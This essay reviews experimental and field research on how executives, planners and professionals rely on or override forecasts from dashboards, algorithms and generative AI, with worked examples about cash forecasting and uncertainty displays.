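Suppose a company faces a cash shortage in 5 months out of 100, and its system flags 4 of them and raises 5 false alarms in other months. The dashboard shows no warning in the remaining 91 months, and nothing is wrong in 90 of those. An executive who investigates every month without a warning will almost always find nothing wrong, so she will probably stop investigating and miss the one shortage the system did not flag. If a data feed breaks, the system may stop detecting a whole class of shortages without any visible change to the dashboard.

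People read alerts well. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a staffing forecast on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts. Asked which days needed action, the staff scored at least 0.94 with every version of the screen, on a scale where 1 means no missed days and no wrong ones. The researchers did not test whether staff would notice a shortage that the system had failed to flag.

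### Single figures, extra digits and colours

A forecast without a range can make people think that the outcome is fairly certain. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, such as economists and financial journalists. When the chart had only a single forecast line, half of the public group correctly answered that they could not tell how uncertain the forecast was, while the other half thought there was little uncertainty. More than three-quarters of the public group put a figure on the chance that inflation would be within a given range, although the chart gave them no basis for one. Nearly all the experts recognised that they could not answer this question, so CFOs may also do better than the public.

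Extra digits might strengthen this impression. The model's output may be 2,413,780, but with a typical error of 710,000, the last five digits mean nothing. *Analysts' EPS Forecasts*, a working paper on forecasts of earnings per share, reports a test of this idea on 92 people recruited online, who played the part of shareholders. They rated a forecast's reliability from −7 to +7. The average rating of a $10.00 forecast was 3.58, but 1.52 when the analyst's report described the forecast as uncertain. For a $10.11 forecast, the average was 3.23 without the warning and 2.83 with it. People seemed to overlook the warning when the number looked exact, but with about 23 people in each group, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

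Later work makes the finding look weaker. Buchanan and Piercey, in *Forecast Rounding, Forecast Uncertainty, Managers’ Language, and Investors’ Judgments* (2023), compared rounded and unrounded forecasts of sales growth, such as 10% and 9.73%. Their first experiment, with MBA students, partly supported an effect on investment decisions, but two more experiments did not. *Investor attention to rounding as a salient forecast feature* (2016) used market data and attributed the response to rounded forecasts mainly to less sophisticated investors. Rounding the balance to 2.4 million is easy and more honest, but it probably won't reduce over-reliance much.

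Simple displays can also improve decisions. In *Visualisation of data in management accounting reports* (2015), students and experienced managers evaluated eight business units on four measures, including sales and delivery reliability. Adding graphs to the tables improved their decisions, especially the managers', without making them more confident. *Navigating through the noise* (2024) found in two experiments that colouring improvements green and declines red made people in a manager's role less affected by random variation when they allocated resources. Those colours compared past results, whereas the green light in our example stands in for the probability of a future shortage.

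### Written explanations

A written explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation of it. The prediction improved their accuracy but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving their accuracy.

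The effect is small and does not always appear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who saw either of two kinds of explanation were no more confident than those who saw none, and did not report relying more on the AI.

Explanations may also change what people look at. Rollwagen's team tracked the eye movements of the hospital staff as they considered six suggested changes to a shift plan. When the suggestions came with one-line reasons, the median share of time spent looking at the plan fell from 71% to 64%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions on average, with or without reasons. An executive might similarly read a dashboard's comment and spend less time on the figures beneath it. None of these experiments tested comments on a company's cash, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

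### When a range helps

Showing a range, the obvious remedy for a misleading single figure, can also make a forecast more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of whom predicted sports results for a bonus. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. For example, some people read that two teams would score 45 points in total, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people tended to follow the forecast more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always significant.

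This effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so showing a range does not protect managers from a bad model, though it may help when they neglect a good one.

Ranges are also easy to misread. The hospital staff scored only 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. They were also less confident in their decisions with the ranges, averaging 3.94 out of 7 compared with 5.00 without them. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* that people trusted ranges more when they were labelled "best case/worst case". That label is wrong for an 80% range, because one outcome in five should fall outside it.

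A reader who understands the range still has to turn it into a decision. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked people to set production levels when each unit of underproduction cost twice as much as a unit of overproduction, or the reverse. Giving people a 50% or 95% range did not improve their decisions, and they adjusted for the unequal costs less well than when they had a single figure. The same problem arises with cash. If each unit of shortfall costs twice as much as a unit of idle cash, the company should plan on a figure that the actual balance has a two-in-three chance of exceeding. In the example this is about 2.1 million, which few people could work out from the ends of an 80% range.

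Ranges seem to work better when the decision is whether to take a precaution. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ranges on weather maps improved precautionary decisions without reducing trust. A treasurer deciding whether to reserve a credit line faces a similar choice. Showing the loan minimum on the same chart as the range, along with the chance that cash will fall below it, would spare her the hardest part of the reasoning.

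A range may also stop people from abandoning a forecaster after a miss. In a second experiment by McMahon and his co-authors, with 1,600 observations from the British public, people forecast inflation after seeing either a single central-bank forecast or a fan chart, which shades the likely outcomes around a central line. At first, those who saw the single forecast stayed closer to the bank's view by 0.03 percentage points. But when inflation then came in far above the forecast and moved away from the bank's longer-term forecast, those who had seen the fan chart stayed closer by 0.25 points. The gap mostly disappeared once the bank issued a new forecast. If executives react the same way, fan charts could reduce algorithm aversion after a large miss.

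All of this assumes the range is about right, but model ranges are often too narrow. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) scored 193,067 forecasts of customer demand on an online marketplace. The 95% ranges contained 92% of outcomes when demand was regular, but far fewer than 95% when it was irregular. The method with the most accurate single-number forecasts ranked eleventh for its ranges. A company that chose its software for a low MAPE should therefore test the ranges separately.

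### Scenarios

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental…*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) used 68 business students to test the effect of describing a good and a bad future in words, which might seem easier to understand than a range. The students saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six products and forecast the next week. The researchers had generated the sales as random variation around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

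Students who saw no scenarios made forecasts that were off by 16.9 units on average. For those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, the average error was 24.3 units when the wording was mild and 23.4 when it was strong. A commercial forecasting package was off by 10.7 units.

After a high week, the students seem to have given more weight to the optimistic scenario, and after a low week to the pessimistic one, so they overreacted to random changes. They were also overconfident with or without scenarios. Their answers implied a standard deviation of roughly 5 or 6 units in both cases, when the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5. A CFO's approval of a scenario page is therefore poor evidence that it improves her forecasts.

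### Past errors and the age of the data

A record of past errors is easier to check than a forecast range because the errors have already happened. It may also influence executives more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from earlier research that feedback on an AI's performance can affect people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

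The hospital staff also tried a screen with a button that opened a comparison of last month's forecasts with the actual results. With this screen, they found 75% of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, compared with 44% when they had only the range. Practice may explain the improvement, because everyone used this version last. They did no better at finding the days with the least uncertain demand forecasts.

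A dashboard needs to show when each data source last loaded, because neither a range nor an error record will reveal that this week's data is incomplete. Showing when the dashboard itself last refreshed is not enough, since it can refresh every hour using month-old invoices. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) provides some evidence that people respond to notes about data quality. In its experiment, non-experts' decisions changed when they saw forecasters' judgements about the quality of the evidence as well as the numerical variation. The experiment did not test data-freshness marks, but they give readers similar information.

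### Two screens for one forecast

Both screens below use the same output from the model, on a day when South's supplier invoices have not loaded for four weeks.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash at end of week 6 | 2,413,780 | 2.4 million (80% range: 1.5 to 3.3 million) |
| Loan minimum | Green light | 1.5 million, with a 10% chance of falling below it |
| Business units | Not shown | North 2.2, South 0.8, Export −0.6 million |
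| Past six-week forecasts | Not shown | Last eight missed by 0.6 million on average |
| Data | "Updated today" | South supplier invoices: last loaded 28 days ago |
| Comment | "Cash has improved because of lower supplier payments." | "Forecast up 0.8 million in a month. Cause not confirmed." |

Screen A shows that the model's central forecast is above the loan minimum. It does not show how likely a breach is, whether any unit is short of cash or whether the data is complete, and the comment gives an executive a reason not to ask about these.

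Screen B shows her that Export needs funding and that the forecast omits some of South's payments. If she knows that South usually pays suppliers 0.2 million a week, she can estimate that about 0.8 million is missing. The forecast then falls to 1.6 million and the chance of a breach rises to 44%, so she should call South and warn the bank before committing any money. She still cannot tell whether North's cash is available to transfer, or whether a large customer is about to stop paying.

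Screen B can also mislead a hurried reader, who may see the 10% chance of a breach and miss the note about the invoices. That figure is correct only if the data is complete, so it would be safer to hide it until the file has loaded.

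## Experiments in which people followed poor forecasts

A dashboard can hide the evidence against a forecast. Several experiments have tested whether people follow poor advice when they have, or could find, good reasons to doubt it. Participants forecast share prices or solved business cases, but none of the tasks involved managing a company's cash. Many participants followed the advice, but automation bias is only one possible reason.

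### Why an executive might move towards a forecast

When an executive raises her forecast from 4.0 to 4.5 million after seeing a model's 5.0 million, at least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Why she moves | A test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | She doesn't know which forecast is better, so she splits the difference. | Does she move as far towards a colleague with the same record? |
| Anchoring | After seeing 5.0 million, she finds numbers near it more plausible. | Does she move towards a number that she knows is random? |
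| Persuasion | The reasons that come with the forecast convince her. | Does she move less when she sees the number without the reasons? |
| Automation bias | She favours the model because it is a system, and discounts evidence against it. | Does she ignore evidence that she would use against a colleague's forecast? |

Averaging one's own forecast with a system's can be sensible, and so can believing that the system has better judgement, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists that belief among the reasons why people follow wrong automated advice. It also lists overlooking signs of an error, which is closer to automation bias. Few experiments vary the source, the reasons and the evidence separately, so most results have more than one possible explanation.

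### Students with a good or a poor algorithm

Tse and colleagues ran their share-price experiment online in December 2020 with 288 students at Osaka University. Each student saw charts of twelve months of share prices, without company names or dates, and forecast the price 30 days later. After ten forecasts, the student saw the same charts again with an algorithm's forecasts and gave final forecasts. For one set of ten charts, students could enter any number, and for another set they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. One randomly chosen final forecast determined a bonus of up to 1,200 yen, which shrank by 60 yen for each percentage point of error.

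About half the students had an algorithm with a stated MAPE of 4.9%. The others had one with a stated MAPE of 18.4%. Some students began with a practice round on ten other charts and then saw their own errors, which averaged about 8%. Others practised and saw the algorithm's errors as well. When students could enter any number, Tse and colleagues recorded these averages:

| Algorithm's stated error | Practice round | Shift rate | Error of first forecast | Error of final forecast |
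| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9% | None | 0.515 | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| 4.9% | Saw own errors | 0.438 | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| 4.9% | Saw both sets of errors | 0.482 | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 18.4% | None | 0.469 | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| 18.4% | Saw own errors | 0.171 | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| 18.4% | Saw both sets of errors | 0.168 | 8.6% | 9.1% |

Without practice, students moved their forecasts about halfway toward the algorithm's, whichever of the two algorithms they had, although one had a stated error nearly four times as large as the other's. They knew the stated error, but someone who has never forecast a share price can't tell whether 18.4% is bad. Students with the poor algorithm even rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than its forecasts, at −0.54 on a scale from −5 to 5. The students seem to have averaged their forecasts with the algorithm's because they didn't know how accurate their own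 were. An executive who reads "MAPE 18%" on a dashboard and has never measured her own error is in much the same position.

Practice let students make the missing comparison. Their average rating of their own forecasts rose to 1.0, and their reliance on the poor algorithm fell by almost two-thirds. Their final forecasts were still about half a percentage point worse than their first ones, so they would have done better to ignore the algorithm completely.

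Practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm. When students had to choose one of the two numbers, those without practice chose the good algorithm's forecast 62% of the time. Students who had practised and seen only their own errors chose it 48% of the time, although those errors were clearly larger than 4.9%. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They also suggest that students had expected to do even worse than 8%, so the practice round raised their confidence. When students could enter any number, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

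When forced to choose between their own forecast and the poor algorithm's, students without practice chose the algorithm's about 48% of the time, and their average error rose from 8.2% to 10.3%. On the charts where they chose it, its average error must therefore have been about 4.5 percentage points higher than their own. Students who had practised and seen their own errors chose it only 20% of the time, but on those charts it raised their average error by about 6.4 points.

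### How much weight the poor algorithm deserved

A shift rate of 0.17 may look like stubborn faith in a bad forecaster, but the formula for the best weight gives almost the same number. With a typical error of 8% for the student and 18.4% for the algorithm, and no correlation between their errors, the best weight on the algorithm is:

8² / (8² + 18.4²) = 64 / 403 = 0.16

If the errors had been independent, moving 0.17 of the way toward the algorithm's forecast would have cut the students' typical error from 8% to about 7.3%. Their errors rose instead, most likely because they were correlated with the algorithm's. Neither a student nor an algorithm can predict next week's profit warning from a price chart, so both will miss it in the same direction. The best weight on the algorithm's forecast falls to zero when the correlation reaches 8 / 18.4, or about 0.43. Above that, the best forecast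 would move slightly away from the algorithm's.

Using MAPE here is an approximation, because the formula requires the standard deviations of unbiased forecasts. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve around zero, MAPE is the same fraction of the standard deviation for each, and the weight is correct. A steady bias or a few very large errors would make the weight inaccurate.

The 18.4% figure is also doubtful, because it came from a large set of test data, and the poor algorithm missed by only 10.1% on the ten practice charts. With that error, the best weight to give the algorithm would be 0.38 if its errors were independent of the students' errors, and would fall to zero only if the correlation between them reached 0.79. Students who had seen both records therefore had some reason to use the algorithm more than they did, although doing so would have made their forecasts worse.

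Students also differed widely from one another. Judging from the standard error, individual shift rates among those who had seen both records had a standard deviation of about 0.38, more than twice the average of 0.17. Error grows faster the further a shift rate is from the best one, so a group with widely scattered rates does worse than one in which everybody moves 0.17 of the way.

For the good algorithm, the formula gives a weight of 0.73 if the errors are independent, and more if they are moderately correlated. By that standard, going halfway was too little, though Tse and colleagues concluded that more reliance would not have made the forecasts significantly better. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar result by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to blend their own judgement with an algorithm's, so they over-rely on the algorithm when their own insight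 is worth more and under-rely on it when their insight is worth less. A habit of averaging can produce both mistakes even in people who have no particular feeling about machines.

Tse and colleagues tested whether students were simply compromising. If they were, the shift rate for the poor algorithm should have been higher when students could enter any number than when they had to choose one of the two forecasts. It was not significantly higher in any group. This test is weak for students without practice, because choosing the algorithm's forecast on half the charts gives the same average, about 0.5, as going halfway on every chart. It is more informative after practice, when the forced-choice rates were only 0.20 and 0.28, so compromising could have raised them.

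Anchoring is harder to exclude because every student saw the algorithm's number just before giving a final answer, and no group saw a number they knew was meaningless. The researchers did rule out loyalty to the algorithm, which the instructions might have encouraged by casting the student as a financial adviser whose own company had built it. When they repeated the experiment without this story, only one comparison differed significantly, and in that one students relied on the algorithm more.

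### Paying for a poor forecast

Tse and colleagues ended by suggesting that people might refuse to pay for a poor algorithm, and that experience might teach them to rely on it less. The same group and a new co-author tested both ideas in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026).

Their first experiment, which ended in June 2024, had 311 Osaka students forecast share prices and then say how many points, from 0 to 10, they would give up for advice. Each point was worth one percentage point of accuracy. Depending on the group, the advice came from an algorithm, from the average forecast of 198 certified investment analysts, or from the average forecast of 233 other students. The researchers described each source but did not reveal its track record.

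Students offered an average of 4.97 points for the algorithm's advice, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for the other students'. The algorithm's advice was the least accurate of the three. Students who received it improved by only 0.07 points, while those in the same group who received no advice improved by 0.50 points by forecasting again. Net of the price, buyers of the algorithm's advice lost about 3.1 points per forecast. The comparison puts the algorithm at a slight disadvantage, because averaging the forecasts of some 200 people cancels many of their errors. But the students had no track record by which to judge any source, so their high offers for the algorithm reflected its reputation.

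The average shift rate was about 0.8 for both the algorithm and the analysts, and 0.57 for the other students. Students seem to have deferred to apparent expertise, whether it came from software or from people with a professional qualification. They should have moved as far towards other students' forecasts if they were merely anchoring on whatever number they saw, and further towards the algorithm's forecasts than the analysts' if they trusted software more than human experts. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because only students who had offered enough money saw the advice, and the main analysis left out the roughly 10% of shift rates that were below 0 or above 1.

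In a second experiment, Hanaki and colleagues gave students more frequent and more detailed feedback, including the net benefit after paying for the advice. The students continued to overpay, especially for the algorithm's advice. They changed their offers mainly when their forecasts became more accurate, and gave less weight to whether the gain covered the price.

Finance professionals may behave differently from these students. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), cited by Hanaki and colleagues, found that experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did. *Financial forecasting in the lab and the field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2025) compared students with qualified investment professionals. The two groups forecast about equally well in the most artificial tasks, but the professionals did better when predicting real events. A CFO's first forecast of her company's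 cash is probably better than a student's first forecast of an unnamed share, so moving halfway to a poor model's forecast would reduce her accuracy more.

### Executives, ChatGPT and the price of Nvidia

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Participants looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company, and privately forecast its share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to discuss the forecast in a small group or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone gave a revised forecast.

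*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who had used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who had talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, while the discussion groups' proved more accurate.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap of $7.31 is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and talking to peers had different effects. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Everyone forecast the same stock over a single month, so the 300 forecasts were not independent tests. If the price ended below most of the forecasts, people who had revised upwards would tend to look less accurate than people who had revised downwards, however well they had reasoned. If Nvidia had soared that month, the same revisions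 could have made the ChatGPT group look more accurate than the peer group. Only a test over many stocks and months could show whether consulting ChatGPT usually makes executives less accurate.

The study had no group that revised its forecasts without ChatGPT or peer discussion. People may change their minds simply because someone asks them again, as the Osaka students did when they improved without advice. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the $5.11 came from ChatGPT, or whether peer discussion made people more cautious than a few minutes alone would have. The study also had no group that used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer, which is closer to how a finance team would work.

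ChatGPT had no live market data in this experiment. It had information about Nvidia's past rapid growth, and language models tend to extend recent patterns, as *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds. Current data would not necessarily have helped. *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* (Pan, Cui and Yang, 2026) tested Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report, on share-price movements that had not yet happened. It predicted their direction no better than chance at any horizon. Its outlook reflected the sentiment of its sources, so in a period of enthusiasm about Nvidia it might also have led executives to raise their forecasts. However, share prices are unusually hard to predict, and a model that forecasts cash using a company's own invoices has far more useful information.

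Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the executives' optimism. ChatGPT may have extended the past trend, and its detailed, confident answers may have made it seem authoritative. ChatGPT does not feel fear when a price soars, whereas people in a group may hold back to avoid looking naive. The experiment did not test these reasons separately. Executives were also more likely to give forecasts with decimals after using ChatGPT, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, though some executives may have just copied the decimals from the screen.

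Averaging doesn't fully explain the peer result either. If the members of each group had only pooled their forecasts, the spread would have narrowed but the overall average would have stayed about the same. Instead, the average fell by $2.20, which suggests that the arguments for caution were more convincing or that cautious people had more influence.

Persuasion could therefore plausibly explain the results in both groups, and much of the rise in the AI group could come from executives averaging their own forecasts with ChatGPT's higher one. To demonstrate automation bias, the researchers would have needed to give executives evidence against ChatGPT's forecast and show that the executives neglected it.

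### Whether the reasons persuade people

If ChatGPT's explanations persuaded the executives, people should shift less toward an AI's recommendation when it comes without reasons. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 employed adults in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products and then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, with or without a short rationale.

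About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Of all participants, 81% revised their choices. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half the suggested change. The rationale made no detectable difference.

The halfway move resembles the students' behaviour in 2020 and fits averaging well. Similar people ended up with riskier or safer pensions depending on which advice they were randomly assigned, so the recommendation caused the change. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Neither recommendation was clearly worse by that standard, so the experiment does not show that people followed bad advice.

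A short, fixed rationale is a weaker test of persuasion than a conversation, in which an executive can ask ChatGPT about each of her doubts and get an answer. The pension experiment is some evidence that not every explanation increases reliance, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a long conversation.

### Consultants with a misleading analysis

The experiment closest to automation bias is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026), which tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks, where GPT-4 greatly improved the quality of their answers. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

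In this case, the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed how it should be interpreted. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews together.

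The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
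| GPT-4 with instruction in prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about one in six of the consultants who would have found the right answer alone got it wrong when they used GPT-4. Among those who were also taught how to prompt it, the share was nearly three in ten. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the instruction made consultants more careful with GPT-4's answers.

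These were errors of commission, because the consultants followed GPT-4's conclusion despite contrary evidence in the interview notes. Most of their colleagues without AI had used that evidence correctly. Averaging can't explain the result, because there is no midpoint between two brands. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reasonably relate the result to earlier research on automation bias.

Persuasion remains a strong alternative explanation. GPT-4 wrote fluent arguments for the wrong brand, and because consultants had to submit a persuasive case of their own, accepting its analysis also saved them writing. The shorter times suggest that some consultants may not have read the interviews closely enough to notice a contradiction. The accuracy figures can't distinguish consultants who overlooked the evidence from those who saw it and dismissed it, and the two groups need different remedies.

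A CFO who judged the consultants' recommendations by their coherence would often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a correct one written without AI. Among the 105 consultants who got the answer wrong, those without AI scored 5.3 for coherence, and using GPT-4 raised the score by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points after adjusting for differences between people. Correct answers written without AI averaged 6.0.

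The researchers used only one case of this kind and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. The participants were also early in their careers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and might well solve the case. That would reduce errors, but consultants who have seen a model succeed many times could be even less likely to notice when it fails.

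### Evidence from finance professionals

Most of the more recent studies of finance professionals, described below, compare the accuracy of stock analysts who have more or less access to AI. None of them measured how many professionals followed a deliberately poor forecast.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examines what happened after FactSet, a financial data service, added generative AI to its product in 2023. Reports by analysts associated with FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and came out sooner. However, the analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to others when they had a lot of information to process. A machine-learning model given the same observable information did not get worse, which suggests a limit in what people can absorb. This is a drawback of using AI, but it looks more like information overload than too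 much trust in a single number.

Other studies of analysts find benefits. *AI-powered Analysts* reports that analysts at brokerage firms with more AI issue more accurate earnings forecasts, partly because AI reduces their fatigue and optimism. In the Nvidia experiment, by contrast, executives became more optimistic after using ChatGPT. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* finds that moderate use of AI improves analysts' accuracy and that heavy use weakens the gain. Neither study assigned AI at random. Firms that invest in AI may also hire better analysts, which could explain the greater accuracy. Analysts may also use AI most when a company is hard to forecast, which could explain the weaker gain from heavy use without any over-reliance.

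*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field study at a large European savings bank. Customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker worked with the AI and had the final say than when the advice came from AI alone, particularly for riskier investments. This also suggests that people do not simply prefer a machine's advice.

An experiment with auditors came closest to changing only the source of the advice. The researchers describe the design in Illinois CPA Society (2026). Auditors had to assess an aggressive discount rate that a client's management had proposed for valuing an asset. A valuation specialist warned them about the rate. The specialist reached the same conclusion in every version but had relied on AI more in some than in others. Before the task, the auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, and the weakest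 often included data analytics and IT.

According to Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice based on AI. This was under-reliance, and it shows that professionals can reject sound advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, in this case because it reminded them of a skill they lacked.

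## When managers override forecasts, and whether it helps

Many people who work with forecasts every day discount sound advice, as the auditors did. An override is a change someone makes to a system's forecast before the company uses it, and in some firms planners override nine forecasts out of ten. Goodwin, in *Why we don’t trust computers to make business predictions*, argues that overriding usually replaces a fairly accurate prediction with an inaccurate one. If so, ignoring good forecasts may cost companies more than following bad ones. Company records support part of this argument. Many overrides are useless or harmful, but others add information the model lacked.

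### Losing confidence after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could earn more by relying on a statistical model than on human judgement. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted the percentile rank of real MBA students among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

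The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Their average confidence in the model was also lower, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. Participants' confidence in their own predictions stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whether or not they had seen their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's.

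Some of this caution was reasonable. The model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and people's by 27, so about a third of those who saw both their own record and the model's had done at least as well as the model in forecasts for 15 students. But the other two-thirds, who had seen the model beat them, were also less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

In two later experiments, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. The correlation between seeing both records and rejecting the model, as implied by the published test results, was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.12 to 0.15 in the airline experiments. The tasks and participants also differed, so the model's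 larger lead over people may not explain the weaker effect. However, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's previous error became smaller.

Goodwin contrasts forecasts with satnavs, which are right so often that drivers stop paying attention. A cash model rarely looks that reliable. Its forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong because the software is designed to filter out random variation and predict only the underlying pattern. Managers therefore see a miss every month, and they may think they see a pattern in the random variation that the computer overlooked.

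Goodwin also describes an experiment on Istanbul share prices in which everyone received the same forecasts. People who believed an algorithm had produced them made larger changes than people who believed a financial expert had. By contrast, the Osaka students who bought advice shifted their estimates equally far towards an algorithm's advice and professional analysts' advice. The results may differ because the Istanbul researchers invited people to improve the forecasts, whereas the Osaka students had paid for theirs.

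### How often planners change forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain, interviewed their forecasters and watched their review meetings. Staff at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the forecasts from its expensive software. At a retailer, four forecasters adjusted only about 8% of more than 26,000 weekly forecasts, but that was still about 500 changes each per week. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

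Many of the changes were tiny, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some forecasters made them to show that they were doing their job. An override rate of 91% therefore doesn't prove algorithm aversion. A planner who trims 1% off every figure is still largely accepting the software's forecasts, and some changes are justified, such as raising a forecast that ignores next month's promotion.

### Reactions to the label "AI"

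People may hold a system to a higher standard when it is called "AI". McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, describe two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when the forecasts came from AI. They also made smaller changes to forecasts as a system improved.

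When performance was the same, the AI label made no significant difference in the laboratory, according to the journal article by McKinley, Brau and Aloysius, but people at the retailer changed AI forecasts significantly more. The laboratory is the cleaner test, because at the retailer the label arrived together with an unfamiliar system. Planners may have changed its forecasts more because they did not yet know how good it was.

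McKinley and his colleagues think that people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. This would fit the Osaka students, who offered the most money for an algorithm whose record they had not seen. But the planners may not have been overreacting when they made large changes to poor forecasts, since they tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low.

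### Which overrides improve accuracy

Whether an override helps depends on its direction and on its size relative to the model's error. If the model forecasts F, the actual figure is A and the person changes the forecast by d, the error shrinks only if d lies between 0 and 2 × (A − F). Suppose a model forecasts month-end cash of 5.0 million and the month closes at 4.6 million:

| Override (millions) | Final forecast | Error |
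| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.00 | 0.40 |
| Cut by 0.05 | 4.95 | 0.35 |
| Cut by 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.10 |
| Cut by 0.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |
| Raise by 0.20 | 5.20 | 0.60 |

An override can't reduce a forecast's error by more than the size of the change, so small overrides are seldom worth the time. Large ones can do much more good or harm. In the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, large overrides tended to help, probably because forecasters have to defend big changes to senior managers and so need a good reason to make them.

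The direction of an override mattered even more. Leaving out the retailer, overrides lowered MAPE by 3.6 percentage points on average, but more than a third of the upward changes went the wrong way. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that allowing only downward changes would have lowered it by more than 20 points. They blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. MAPE probably exaggerates the damage, because a forecast that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent, while one that is too low can miss by at most 100%. The count of changes in the wrong direction is unaffected. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a later journal article on the same data, also reports that upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy and that small ones often damaged it.

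In Goodwin's data, overrides improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, so the data support overriding more than his article does. The improvement would have been much larger if people had changed fewer forecasts and been less optimistic.

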